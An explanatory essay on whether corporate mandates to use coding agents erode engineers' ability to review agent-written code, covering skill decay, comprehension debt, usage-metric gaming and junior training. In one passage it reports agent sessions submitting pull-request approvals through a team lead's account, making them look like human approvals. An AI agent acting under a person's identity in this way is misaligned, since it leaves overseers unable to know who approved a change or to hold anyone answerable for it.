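# AI mandates in software firms and engineers' ability to review agent-written code

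## What coding agents changed in software work and what code review is for

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task by itself. It reads the existing code, edits it, runs the tests and submits the result. Many software firms now require their engineers to use coding agents and rely on the same engineers to check the agents' work. These two demands may conflict, because engineers have mostly learned to judge code while writing and repairing it. An engineer who stops doing that work may in time get worse at spotting problems in a change. Whether this happens depends first on which parts of the work the agents have taken over.

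### One change, written two ways

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice when they press the "pay" button twice. Before agents, an engineer would reproduce the double charge on her own machine and read the payment code until she knew why it happened. She would choose a fix, such as keeping a list of processed payments so that the shop could refuse a repeat. Then she would write the code and its tests, fix whatever broke, and open a pull request, which is a proposed change to a codebase, submitted for checking before it is merged into the shared version. A colleague would read the change, ask questions, perhaps insist on a correction, and approve it. Someone would then release it to customers.

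With a coding agent, the engineer describes the fault and what should happen instead. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) describes how agents then read the repository, plan a change across several files, run commands and tests, revise the code when something fails, and deliver a finished change. In Bhati's phase-by-phase comparison with older practice, people are left with four jobs: stating the intent, choosing among designs that agents propose, reviewing the code, and approving its release. The engineer in the example no longer reproduces the fault or looks for its cause, and she makes none of the failed attempts that would have taught her how the payment code behaves.

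In some firms, agents also do part of the code review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI review and so has an interest in a high number.

Agents became capable of all this quickly. In October 2023, researchers at Princeton introduced SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real issues from established Python projects, and the best system they tried resolved about 2% of them. By April 2026, according to Bhati's figures, the best agent resolved 78% of a filtered version. The benchmark somewhat overstates agents' ability on everyday tasks, because it leans towards bug fixes and supplies tests that those tasks often lack. But AI companies have released several newer models since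 April.

The volume has grown even faster. GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code, counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft. That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Rojas (2026) notes in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true number could be higher, and that it counts first drafts, not lines of code. Agent-started requests may also take longer to check, because 87% of them change more than one file, compared with 79% of other requests.

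Figures for individual firms are higher. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024. But nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, and firms and surveys measure different things. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's figure alongside a survey by Sonar, a software company, whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

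### What review is for

In code review, a person or program other than the author reads and approves a pull request. The practice descends from the inspections that Michael Fagan formalised in 1976, in which a group went through code line by line in long meetings. Most firms found that too slow. Its replacement, which *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) calls modern code review, is informal, runs through a software tool and happens all the time. At Google, the median developer did four reviews a week and the median change waited less than four hours for acceptance, according to a 2018 study cited in *Code Review as Decision-Making* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025).

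Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 Microsoft staff review code and interviewed them, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing, ranked first by 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects. Twice as many concerned making code tidier or more readable. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 pointed to logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and five to security. The researchers warned teams against relying on review for quality assurance.

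Those numbers come from one company in 2012, and a count of comments cannot show how many defects the reviewers missed. They do suggest that reviewers seldom raised deep faults even well before coding agents. Review probably still helps. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that software with more review participation has fewer defects after release, although careful teams may also do other things that reduce defects.

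Review also spreads knowledge of the code. All but one of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed brought this up unprompted. One manager wanted to use reviews to train "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understood. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) draws together five qualitative studies of what industry expects from review, and lists knowledge sharing, team awareness and shared ownership alongside finding defects.

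*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents could do this part too. It proposes replacing human approval with an agent's sign-off, backed by test results and security scans. Agents would also explain each change on demand, more fully than a busy senior engineer would in a rushed comment. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues expect automation to lose most of the benefit, because knowledge transfer and shared ownership happen between people. The disagreement is about how people learn a codebase. Explanations on demand help engineers who ask for them, but having to approve a change gives a reviewer a reason to understand it even if she isn't curious.

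The last purpose of review, making someone answerable for a change, has had less study. The managers at Microsoft spoke of transparency, meaning partly that nobody should be able to slip in a change in secret. Agents complicate this because they can act through a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial-technology startup that required approval by someone other than the author before merging. Agent sessions submitted 88 approvals of engineers' pull requests through the lead's account. One engineer also had agents read the changes and draft the reviews, but checked their findings and the exact wording before anything went out under his or her name. The platform shows both kinds of approval as coming from a named person. The same engineer once approved two agent-built changes on condition that someone first correct a misleading figure. The platform recorded the approvals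 without the condition, and both changes were merged without the correction.

### What a reviewer has to be able to do

In the shop example, the agent's fix keeps a list of processed payments and rejects any repeat. The code is clean and the tests pass, but the shop runs on several servers and each keeps its own list in memory. A second click can reach a server that has no record of the first payment, in which case the customer still pays twice.

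To catch this, a reviewer has to read code she did not write, work out what it is meant to achieve, and then imagine circumstances the tests leave out. If she suspects a fault, she may have to run the system and track it down, as in ordinary debugging. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues saw much the same sequence when they asked ten developers at a multinational software company to think aloud through 34 reviews. The developers first looked for the context of the change and the reason for it. Then they cycled through understanding a piece of code, assessing it, and deciding whether to comment, look for more information, run the code or vote.

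The researchers liken this to recognition-primed decision-making, a theory that the psychologist Gary Klein built from studies of fire and military commanders. An experienced commander recognises that a situation resembles earlier ones, so he knows what to expect and what to try. He imagines carrying out the likeliest action before taking it, rather than listing and comparing the options. If reviewers work this way, they depend on a stock of remembered cases. For example, a reviewer who has once traced a double charge across two servers will be suspicious of code that keeps a list in memory. The study had only ten participants, so it can support a description of how reviewers think but provides little evidence of how well they review.

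Knowing the particular code also matters. Programmers in Bacchelli and Bird's survey rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding of the change. Of the 873 respondents, 91% said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed. These figures reflect opinions, though the respondents did reviews every week. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a finding that an engineer who changes employer can need up to a year to become effective at review, even though her general skills carry over.

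### Three reasons to miss the same fault

When people say that AI is making engineers lose their skills, they may mean any of several losses. Three reviewers could all read the shop's fix carefully and approve it, each for a different reason.

A junior engineer may never have learned to ask what happens when two requests reach two machines, because agents have written such code for her since her first job. This is a failure of skill formation, which means learning a skill for the first time. A senior colleague used to track down faults of this kind every month, but he has not done so for two years and no longer thinks to ask the question. This is skill decay, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The third reviewer still has the skill and would object if she knew that the shop runs on several servers. She doesn't know because agents built that part of the system and nobody on the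 team has studied it. Her team has comprehension debt, a gap between the code it owns and the code its members understand.

Practice in debugging might restore the senior engineer's skill, while the junior needs teaching. Neither would help the third reviewer much, because she needs time with her own codebase. The problems also require different tests. A trial on unfamiliar code, with all the necessary context supplied, measures general skill, while questions about a team's own system detect comprehension debt. To distinguish a skill that decayed from one that never formed, a firm needs some record of what the person could do earlier, which firms rarely keep.

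### From the mandate to the missed defect

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, use "mandate" for any top-down commitment to AI-driven productivity, from a stated expectation, as at Shopify, to the dismissal of engineers who would not adopt the tools, as at Coinbase. The case that such mandates undermine review rests on four claims, and each has to hold:

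1. Mandates raise the use of coding agents.
2. Using agents reduces the hands-on work that engineers do.
3. Less hands-on work lowers reviewer skill, meaning the chance that a reviewer who reads a change attentively finds a serious defect in it.
4. Lower reviewer skill lets more defects through.

Company documents and tool logs can help show whether mandates raise the use of coding agents, which engineers were adopting anyway. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labeled as AI-authored rose to about 90% after the mandate. But the mandate reached everyone on the same date, so the researchers could not separate its effect from that of other changes at the time, including better models.

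Logs also provide limited evidence about hands-on work. Yang and colleagues start from the premise that developers now spend more time reviewing code than writing it. Pull request counts cannot show whether engineers do less hands-on work, because an engineer might spend the hours an agent saves on harder code or on debugging the agent's mistakes. She would then keep much of the practice that the argument assumes she loses.

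The claim about skill is the hardest to test. Experiments can compare what people learn with and without AI, but most last hours or days, and skills may take years to decay. Longer records exist for doctors and pilots, but their work differs from programming in ways that limit the comparison. A serious counter-argument is that reviewing is itself practice. An engineer who reads twice as many changes may build her stock of remembered cases faster, if she reads the changes closely and later learns which ones failed.

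Records of defects and production failures bear on the last claim, but they are easy to misread. Tests and AI reviewers also stop defects, so reviewer skill could fall for some time before customers noticed. Defects could also rise without any loss of skill if reviewers ran out of time. That time pressure is well documented. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms and found that after they adopted agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A firm whose reviewers are short of time can hire more of them or slow the agents down, but extra hours will not help much if reviewers look carefully and still cannot see the fault.

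The most direct way to tell the two apart is to seed a defect, which means deliberately putting an error in a change to see whether reviewers find it. If a reviewer has ample time and the context she needs but still misses the error, that suggests a lack of skill. Ordinary review records can't separate the two, and they may become scarcer. Zed, a company that makes a code editor, has built a tool in which developers and agents write, review and integrate changes inside a conversation, without pull requests. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) points out that a project that turns pull requests off drops out of every new sample researchers draw from pull request data.

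## What firms have required of their engineers, and where they have retreated

AI mandates differ in how much of an engineer's own work they displace. Some firms have only required engineers to show that they can use an AI tool, so an engineer may still write most of her code herself. Others have set a target for the share of code that AI writes, which forces engineers to hand over some of the writing. Firms have also made several demands that fall between these two.

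### From a stated expectation to dismissal

On 7 April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, sent staff a memo telling everyone to learn to apply AI to their jobs, which he called "a baseline expectation" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No AI, no job*, Shopify would ask about AI use in performance and peer reviews, and teams that wanted to hire would first have to show why AI could not do the work.

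Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, made a similar announcement on 28 April 2025. He said Duolingo would be "AI-first", managers would assess employees on their use of AI, and teams could hire only for work they could not automate. Natalie Glance, his chief engineering officer, told engineers to try AI first on every task and warned that productivity expectations would rise. Micha Kaufman, chief executive of the freelance marketplace Fiverr, told staff to double or triple their output and try to automate their own jobs.

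Meta made AI use a formal part of performance reviews in 2026, after asking employees the year before to document their "AI-driven impact". *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the assessment affects promotions and bonuses. Managers are supposed to judge how well people use AI to speed up their work and improve results. But Meta can also track how many lines of code an engineer wrote with AI assistance, according to a press report summarised in Slashdot's *Tech Firms Aren't Just Encouraging Their Workers To Use AI*. Sources disagree on whether Google ties AI use to reviews. Abdullahi wrote in February 2026 that it had not formally done so, while the press report summarised by Slashdot says it was doing so for some software engineers that year.

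Other firms measure AI use directly. Managers at Amazon Web Services have dashboards showing how much each engineer uses AI tools, and they consider this when deciding on promotions. Salesforce counts each engineer's tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write. *How Salesforce Engineering Operationalized AI Productivity at Scale*, by Wei, Shankar and Nimmagadda, describes how the company "directed" its development teams to build AI into their daily work. Within three weeks, more than 90% of engineers in six large divisions were using the tools. The Washington Post reported in November 2026 that some workplaces require employees to use a specific number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms.

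Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had given engineers until the end of the week to set up AI coding tools, though they did not yet have to use them every day. He held a Saturday meeting with the engineers who had missed the deadline and fired those without a good reason. In September, Armstrong wrote on X that AI generated about 40% of the code Coinbase produced each day and that he wanted more than 50% by October.

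Few figures exist on how many people face such demands. In an October 2025 survey by Section, an AI consulting firm, 42% of tech-industry workers said their direct manager expected them to use AI in daily work, up from 32% eight months earlier. Section earns money from AI adoption, so it has a reason to publicise a rising number. Its question also covers everything from a manager's casual encouragement to a quota, so the survey does not measure how many workers could lose pay or a promotion for using too little AI.

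### Why managers wanted mandates

One reason to mandate AI tools is that employees often ignore tools that might help them. According to press reports that Abdullahi cites, Meta found in internal surveys that many engineers were not using the available AI tools consistently, and it responded by tying use to performance reviews.

Evidence from another industry suggests that a mandate can get people to start using an AI tool. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a large medical-device company in China that built an AI assistant for finding and summarising internal information. Only 14.8% of employees tried it in its first month. The company then required about 5,000 people, including sales, research and office staff, to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned those who missed the target and fined repeat offenders 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. Another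 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time in April, when the requirement took effect, and 9.1% more did so in May. Because the rule reached everyone at once, the researchers treat the rise as descriptive, but such a sharp jump is hard to explain without the mandate.

Executives also argue that learning to use AI is in employees' interest. Kaufman told Fiverr's staff that their value in the industry would drop if they did not. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud-storage company Box, wants to automate tedious work and use the savings to do more. Von Ahn described AI as a way to work faster at the same or better quality, and said that the sooner people learned to use it responsibly, the better off they would be.

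Amazon has sometimes judged its engineers by token use, adoption of AI tools, and the number of code changes and reviews. Terkowitz (2026), a senior engineer and vice-president at Amazon, explains why in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. He would prefer to use long-term results for customers and the business, but these arrive late, are hard to measure and have many causes. He calls the metrics Amazon has used "deeply flawed" but reports that they correlate well with the results it cares about. He credits this partly to higher productivity in the teams that have embraced AI most. Amazon's better teams may also have adopted the tools earlier, in which case pushing a weaker team to use more tokens might do little for its results.

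Software engineers may need less pressure to use AI than the medical-device company's staff. Some employees at Autodesk, which makes design software, secretly used coding tools, such as Cursor, that the company had at first blocked. Salesforce's own account is inconsistent about what caused its 90% adoption. Wei and colleagues first explain that the company directed teams to use AI, then write that the tools gained traction "not because they were mandated" but because they made work more efficient. Either explanation could fit a fast rise in use.

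### Why counting use encourages useless use

Managers want engineers to do useful work with AI, but they can't easily see how useful each piece of work was. They can see how many tokens it consumed. Engineers can use tokens with very little effort, so if promotions depend on token use, an engineer gains by giving an agent something to do even without a good use for it. People in the industry call this "tokenmaxxing".

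Amazon employees reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb Kirorank, an unofficial internal leaderboard of AI use. Amazon shut the leaderboard down in May 2026 because of the cost of the wasted computing. Meta employees ran a leaderboard of the company's 250 heaviest token users until the spring of 2026. Both episodes show that people respond to a ranking, even one their employer did not set up, but neither shows what share of the recorded use was wasteful.

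Because Gong and colleagues had the text of every query at the medical-device company, they could determine that 31% of queries under the 200-query requirement either repeated something the same employee had already asked that month or had nothing to do with work. Among employees who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity stayed low for the first half of each month and surged towards the deadline.

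The company later halved the requirement to 100 because branches complained that it took too much time. Headquarters announced the change in an informal memo, which some branches treated as binding and others as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched at once in July 2025, others switched later, and 15 kept enforcing the old requirement until the end of the year. This uneven timing let the researchers compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut use by 29 queries per employee a month, about 30% of the average. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop, and the number of useful queries barely changed. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the more than 500 sales employees whose results the researchers could track.

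The sales result may not carry over to engineering, because asking an assistant for a customer's records is very different from having an agent rewrite a payment system. The gaming probably does carry over, because it depends only on the count being easy to raise. An engineer who runs an agent on pointless tasks while writing the real code herself raises her firm's adoption figures without losing any practice. Token counts could therefore exaggerate how much hands-on work engineers have given up.

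A target for AI-written code is harder to meet with throwaway tasks, because the code has to end up in the product. Engineers could still meet it by submitting longer changes than necessary, which someone would have to review. Terkowitz warns that measuring people by lines of code encourages complexity. In September 2026 Lütke complained that some Shopify workers were producing "slop grenades", his name for AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review.

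Firms can reward the results of using AI instead of the amount used. Omnisend, a marketing-software company, gives raises of 2% to 4% to employees it considers outstanding users of AI. It judges them on the time and money they save, concrete outcomes, and how many colleagues adopt their methods (Munis, 2026, *I'm not going to force you*). These measures are harder to fake than a token count. But an engineer who approves agent-written code after a quick look also saves time, and any fault she misses may not cause problems until long after she gets the raise.

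### The productivity pressure paradox

Pressure to produce more can also stop engineers from learning to use AI well. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 54 developers at a large software company that strongly promoted AI. The researchers recruited pairs of teammates matched by role, seniority and main programming language. One member of each pair used GitHub Copilot, the company's approved AI coding tool, much more often than the other. Over the eight weeks tracked in spring 2025, the typical frequent user opened it on 33 days and the typical infrequent user on five or six.

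Many of the developers said management expected more from them because they had access to AI, which often meant tighter deadlines. Learning to use the tool well took time they no longer had. After a few discouraging attempts, they went back to the methods they knew in order to finish on schedule, so the expected gains never came. One developer called it "a chicken or egg problem" because better prompting might make him faster, but he would have to sacrifice some productivity to learn it. The researchers named this the productivity pressure paradox.

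The paradox complicates the argument that mandates erode skill, because developers who return to writing code by hand under pressure keep practising. But in 2025 developers often had to break a task into small pieces and correct the tool's output. Today's agents can finish many tasks from a short description, so developers on tight deadlines may now find it quicker to delegate the work, and could get less hands-on practice as a result. The study did not examine how pressure affected the care people took in review.

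A mandate also appears to be only one influence on how much AI an engineer uses. The two developers in each pair had the same manager and policies but differed widely in how much they used Copilot. Frequent users tended to treat it as a collaborator and try another approach when it failed, while infrequent users more often saw it as a minor feature and gave up sooner.

These findings come from volunteers, and the researchers counted only Copilot use, so they may have classed someone who preferred another AI tool as an infrequent user. The interviews show how developers explained their own behaviour, but cannot establish that deadlines caused it. The researchers propose giving people time, through scheduled learning days or temporarily lower output targets, along with demonstrations on the team's own code. Some participants already had three to five learning days per semester. In 2025, Glance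 likewise advised Duolingo's engineers to spend 10% of their time experimenting with AI tools, while also telling them to expect higher productivity targets.

### Where firms have pulled back

Duolingo dropped AI use from its performance reviews within a year. Von Ahn said on a podcast in April 2026 that employees had asked whether the company just wanted them to use AI for its own sake. He had come to think the policy pushed AI into work where it did not fit. He said the priority was doing the job as well as possible, and that AI could often help with that, but "if it can't, I'm not going to force you". He added that AI-written code can be hard to debug and that companies would need engineers for a long time. He did not imply that engineers had been losing skill, and removing the metric does not mean they now use agents less.

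Amazon's change is smaller. In the memo to its engineers, published on 27 October 2026, Terkowitz wrote that if someone's work does not benefit from current AI tools, "that is a finding, not a failing". The engineer should document why, share the explanation with colleagues and take it to a manager. On paper, engineers who find no use for AI no longer have to invent one. This could matter to many people. WalkMe, which sells software that helps companies get staff to use new technology, found in a global survey that more than a third of employees had skipped AI on some tasks because it would interrupt their work or take longer.

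But Terkowitz also urged engineers who had not yet brought AI into their daily work to do so "as soon as possible". Amazon has kept its usage metrics, and he considers it appropriate for people to take them into account when thinking about their careers. He suggested that managers look closely at the teams or people near the 10th percentile of AI use, to learn why they use so little, and near the 90th, to check whether their output has risen to match. An Amazon engineer who rarely uses agents may therefore still have to explain why. Sina's *重磅｜亚马逊更新工程师标准，AI领导力也要升级* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the memo, notes that managers are themselves required to have used AI tools for real production work and to be able to describe one task where AI helped and another where it did not.

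Firms have retreated partly to save money. Osmonbekov cites an Axios report that one unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Anthropic's Claude models in one month because it had set no limits on employees' use. A firm that cuts its token bill may also cut pointless use, but saving money alone gives it no reason to return to engineers the work that agents do well.

The Washington Post's "Why mandating AI use in the workplace can backfire" (November 2026) raises a different objection. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) reproduces much of it. Arvind Karunakaran, who studies management at Stanford University, told the Post that mandates may raise productivity in the short term. Over time, according to a report he co-authored, employees tend to feel devalued and disengaged, and find ways to satisfy the requirement without thinking. He recommends presenting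 AI as a chance to build skills and advance careers, and letting employees experiment and share what works. If his account is right, disengagement might also lower review depth, the attention a reviewer gives a change, even if the reviewer's ability to find defects stayed the same.

### Review skills in the mandates

When firms mention learning in these mandates, they nearly always mean learning to use AI. Duolingo allotted 10% of working time to experimenting with AI tools. Meta built an internal game in which employees earn badges for AI milestones. Salesforce held demonstrations of AI techniques, the first attended by more than 400 engineers, and planned to issue prompt templates and guides to secure use. Wei and colleagues do not discuss how engineers will remain able to judge the resulting code. They credit AI with better code quality but give no defect figures, and they treat rising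 token consumption as evidence of faster development.

Armstrong came closest to addressing review. When he announced Coinbase's target for AI-written code, he said that people had to review and understand that code, and that some parts of the business could not use it. But this requirement doesn't give engineers any practice that would keep them good at reviewing. Amazon asks its engineers to judge where AI helps, which is useful but different from being able to find faults in a finished change. The measures that Terkowitz calls flawed include the number of reviews, which a reviewer can raise by reading less carefully.

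None of the demands that these companies have published, or that journalists have reported, includes protected time for debugging without AI or a test of whether reviewers still find defects. This does not prove that the companies neglect review skills, because a firm would not normally put its training programme or review rules in a memo about AI adoption, and individual teams may do far more than head office asks. The documents also contain little about enforcement, and managers may differ in whether they use dashboards to block promotions.

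Adoption figures also don't show what engineers have stopped doing. Salesforce reports that 90% of its engineers use AI, but that figure counts someone who asks for help with documentation the same as someone who has not written a function by hand in months. Few firms seem to have better information. *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?* (Kapani, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 600 people by LeadDev, a publisher and events company for engineering leaders. Only 31% of organisations measured the impact of their AI developer tools, up from 18% a year earlier, and another 48% were still working out how to measure success. Only 26% of respondents had seen a significant gain in productivity. If most firms do not yet measure productivity, the benefit managers bought these tools for, it seems unlikely that many are measuring whether their reviewers are getting worse.

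## Why less hands-on work could weaken review

Decades before coding agents, engineers automated industrial plants and aircraft cockpits and left people to supervise the machinery. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that operators were supposed to step in when the automatic system failed, but automation had taken away the work of running the process themselves, which was how they had learned to do that.

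### What supervisors lose when they stop doing the work

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, began with manual control. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and in few steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may perform like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation.

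Bainbridge made a similar argument about diagnosis, which is closer to code review than manual control is. Operators diagnose a fault using what they know about how the plant behaves. They recall that knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge held that they develop it only by using it and finding out whether it worked. She expected people to forget much of what they learned in a classroom if the teaching didn't include practical exercises. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that no one could expect later generations to have those skills. Today's senior engineers likewise learned to program before agents existed, so a firm might notice no decline in its reviews until they leave.

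Supervisors may also stop paying attention. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay alert for rare events much longer than half an hour. Making an operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A rule that someone must approve every pull request could fail the same way.

The comparison with code review has limits. A plant operator may have seconds or minutes to respond, whereas a reviewer can often leave a pull request until the next day, and Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. She also observed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their normal work. The most reliable systems may require the most training because their operators rarely have to intervene. By this reasoning, a reviewer who keeps catching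 agents' mistakes may keep her skills, and she could be more likely to lose them once agents make fewer mistakes.

### How one shallow review could weaken the next

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of how agents could affect review. The researchers sampled 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads in which practitioners discussed code review in 2025 and 2026. They used language models to label the claims, then built a causal model largely by hand. The causal model has 26 factors, such as review load and reviewer skill, and 67 relationships between them.

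Agents let each engineer produce many more changes, but the team has no more reviewers than before, so each change gets less attention. Reviewers also tire after hours of this work and read even less carefully. Agent-written code is harder to review because it tends to look polished even where it is wrong. When something looks odd, the reviewer may have no colleague to ask, because no human decided to write it that way.

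A reviewer who skims gets less practice at finding faults, so her skill grows more slowly. She also learns less about the code, which adds to the team's comprehension debt. Suppose she skims the online shop's fix for double charges and never learns that each server keeps its own list of payments. If an agent later writes refund code that relies on those lists, she is less likely to notice that a customer could receive the same refund twice. Code she doesn't understand also takes longer to review, which gives her another reason to skim.

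The model includes another way engineers could lose reviewer skill, even if they read every change attentively. Time spent reviewing reduces time spent programming, and many practitioners believe that people need to know how to build software before they can judge it.

The same relationships can also work in a team's favour. A reviewer who distrusts agents' code reads it more closely, finds more faults and gets better at finding them. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that AI does not determine whether review gets weaker or stronger, because teams can decide which changes need a careful human reading and who should do it.

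The researchers proposed this theory and state that they have not tested it. Their evidence for each relationship in it is usually that practitioners assert the relationship or describe experiences that imply it. People who write publicly about AI include many early adopters and companies with products to sell, and AI may have written some of the posts. Practitioners also disagreed enough about three relationships, including the effect of fully automated review on code quality, that the researchers marked them as contested.

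The model also doesn't specify how large each effect is, so it cannot show how serious the loops are. If each loss of skill caused a further loss one-tenth as large, the total loss would be only about 11% larger than the original, but if each further loss were as large as the one before, skill would keep falling. Practitioners' accounts aren't enough to determine which case is closer to the truth.

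### When a loss of skill lets more defects through

Even a large loss of skill does little damage if nobody was reading the code carefully to begin with. A simple formula shows why:

escaped defects = V × d × (1 − c × a × s)

V is the number of changes in a given period, and d is the share of them that contain a serious defect. Review coverage, c, is the share of changes that at least one human reviews. Attention, a, is the share of those reviews in which someone reads attentively. Reviewer skill, s, is the chance that an attentive reader finds the defect. Multiplying c, a and s gives the share of serious defects that reviewers catch.

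This example uses invented numbers for two teams. Each produces 300 changes a month, and 10% of the changes contain one serious defect, so each team has 30 defects to find. The hurried team reviews 70% of its changes and reads 30% of those attentively, while the careful team reviews 90% and reads 50% of those attentively. Reviewer skill then falls from 0.6 to 0.45 on both teams.

| Invented team | Coverage (c) | Read attentively (a) | Skill (s) | Defects that escape each month |
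|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 26.2 |
| Hurried | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 27.2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 21.9 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 23.9 |

The loss of skill lets through about one more defect a month in the hurried team and about two more in the careful team, because skill matters more when reviewers pay attention. In the hurried team, only about six of the 30 defective changes get an attentive reading, so even perfectly skilled reviewers would miss the other 24. That team would gain more from reading carefully than from regaining the lost skill. If it read half of its reviewed changes attentively, it would catch 4.7 defects a month at the lower skill level, compared with the 3.8 it caught before its reviewers lost any skill.

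Suppose agents double the hurried team's output to 600 changes, but its reviewers can still read only the same number attentively. Escaped defects rise from about 26 to 56 a month, and the fall in skill still adds only about one defect. A firm in this position could lose a quarter of its reviewers' skill without seeing it in the defect count, because the shortage of attention would account for nearly all of the increase.

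The formula assumes that skimming catches nothing and that reviewers choose which changes to read carefully without regard to risk. In practice, they may read payment code carefully and skim the documentation. They would then give more of the serious defects a careful reading, so their skill would matter more. The formula also leaves out tests and AI reviewers, which may catch some of what people miss. Finally, it treats attention and skill as independent, but Agarwal and colleagues expect a long period of shallow reviewing to reduce skill as well.

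### Why a firm may not pay to keep the skill

The ability to judge code well prevents production failures, but engineers can take it to almost any other software firm. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1964 that firms invest too little in such general skills because competitors can hire the people they train. If a firm pays for its engineers to practise debugging, it bears the whole cost and a rival may get much of the benefit. Knowledge of the firm's own codebase is worth much less elsewhere, so the firm has a stronger incentive to reduce comprehension debt than to maintain its engineers' general skill.

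Firms have nonetheless trained generations of junior engineers, mainly because they needed the work done. The central point of *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) depends on this training having been a by-product of ordinary employment.

 Firms hired juniors to do entry-level tasks, and the profession gained its future experts along the way.

*The AI Becker problem*, by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, explains how training junior staff used to pay for itself. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which covers the cost of training her even if she later leaves. If AI reviews the contracts instead, the firm has to pay for her training without that income. Each firm can still hope to hire seniors whom other firms have trained, but if they all rely on this, there will eventually be too few seniors to hire.

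AI also gives firms a reason to keep training people, because an expert who directs AI tools may produce far more than experts used to. Luis Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that "it's a race between the two" effects. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models them using the value a fully trained person produces with AI, divided by what AI produces alone. If this ratio is above about 2.72 (the mathematical constant *e*), apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI. If it is lower, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it altogether. The exact threshold depends on the model's assumptions, but the logic applies to software. The more engineers add to what agents can do alone, the more reason a firm has to train them.

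Automation could weaken juniors' training even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models juniors who learn by working alongside an expert. When machines take over routine tasks, the best experts need fewer juniors for each project, so some juniors end up with weaker mentors, learn less, and later become weaker mentors themselves. These juniors cannot pay to work with the best experts because they have no savings and cannot borrow against skills they have yet to acquire. The effect reverses if automation saves the best experts enough time to run more projects and take on more juniors overall.

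A firm could also give juniors harder work. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) presents a model in which, once a tool covers the routine tasks, juniors become experts only by doing work the tool can't do. The firm has to let them do that work unaided and take responsibility for the results, and accept lower quality while they learn. A manager with a deadline and a target for AI-written code has little reason to do so.

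### What has happened to junior hiring

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied résumés and job advertisements from about 281,000 US firms, up to March 2025. They counted 10,433 firms as adopters because each had advertised at least one job integrating generative AI into its work. Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to the others, while senior employment showed no break in its trend. The decline came mostly from reduced junior hiring. Departures also fell, but by much less than hiring.

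After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, adopters' advertisements for junior jobs mentioned tasks that AI can help with less often, although the statistical evidence for this is modest. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that tasks previously typical of senior jobs replaced them. If juniors' actual work changed in the same way, they lost routine work without gaining harder work, and so missed the kind of practice that *The Capability Transfer* describes as necessary.

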